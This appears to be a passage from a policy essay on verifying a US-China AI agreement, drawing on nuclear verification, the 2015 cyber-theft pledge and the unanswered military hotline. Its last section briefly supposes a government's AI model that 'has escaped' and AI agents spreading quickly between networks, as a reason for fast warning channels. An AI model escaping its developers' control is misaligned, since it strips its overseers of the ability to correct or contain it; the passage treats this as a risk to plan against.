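Nuclear history also suggests working on verification before there is a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander note that American and Soviet experts collaborated on satellite monitoring, inspections and data exchange. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring devices together even if neither government has agreed to a limit.

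### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

In 2015, Xi and Obama promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. They set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime but no inspections. To check compliance, each government relied on its own intelligence and on security firms that investigated break-ins.

Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had begun before the deal, so the promise may explain only part of it. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied. Such disputes were hard to settle because the deal's wording allowed ordinary spying. Investigators had to show why someone had stolen a file as well as who had done it.

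An AI agreement that banned training "for military purposes" would have the same flaw, while a limit on the number of operations used in training would not depend on anyone's motives. But a secret training run would be harder to detect than hacking, because hackers leave traces on the victim's computers and a training run leaves none in the other country.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

Since 2008, American and Chinese defence officials have had a direct telephone link for use in a crisis, but neither side is obliged to answer it. Checking whether the other side answers is simple, because the caller knows at once. In 2023 Beijing refused the American defence secretary's call about the balloon, saying that the United States had spoiled the atmosphere for talks by shooting it down.

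China's leaders were treating a conversation as a favour they could withhold. They might also withhold the incident channel if Washington announced new chip controls during an AI emergency.

Unlike that call, an AI warning can be a written message from the government whose model has escaped, and the other side's engineers can act on it even if their leaders refuse to talk. But speed matters more for an AI warning, because AI agents can spread between networks much faster than a balloon crosses a continent. The two governments should therefore record how long each message takes to reach someone who can act on it.
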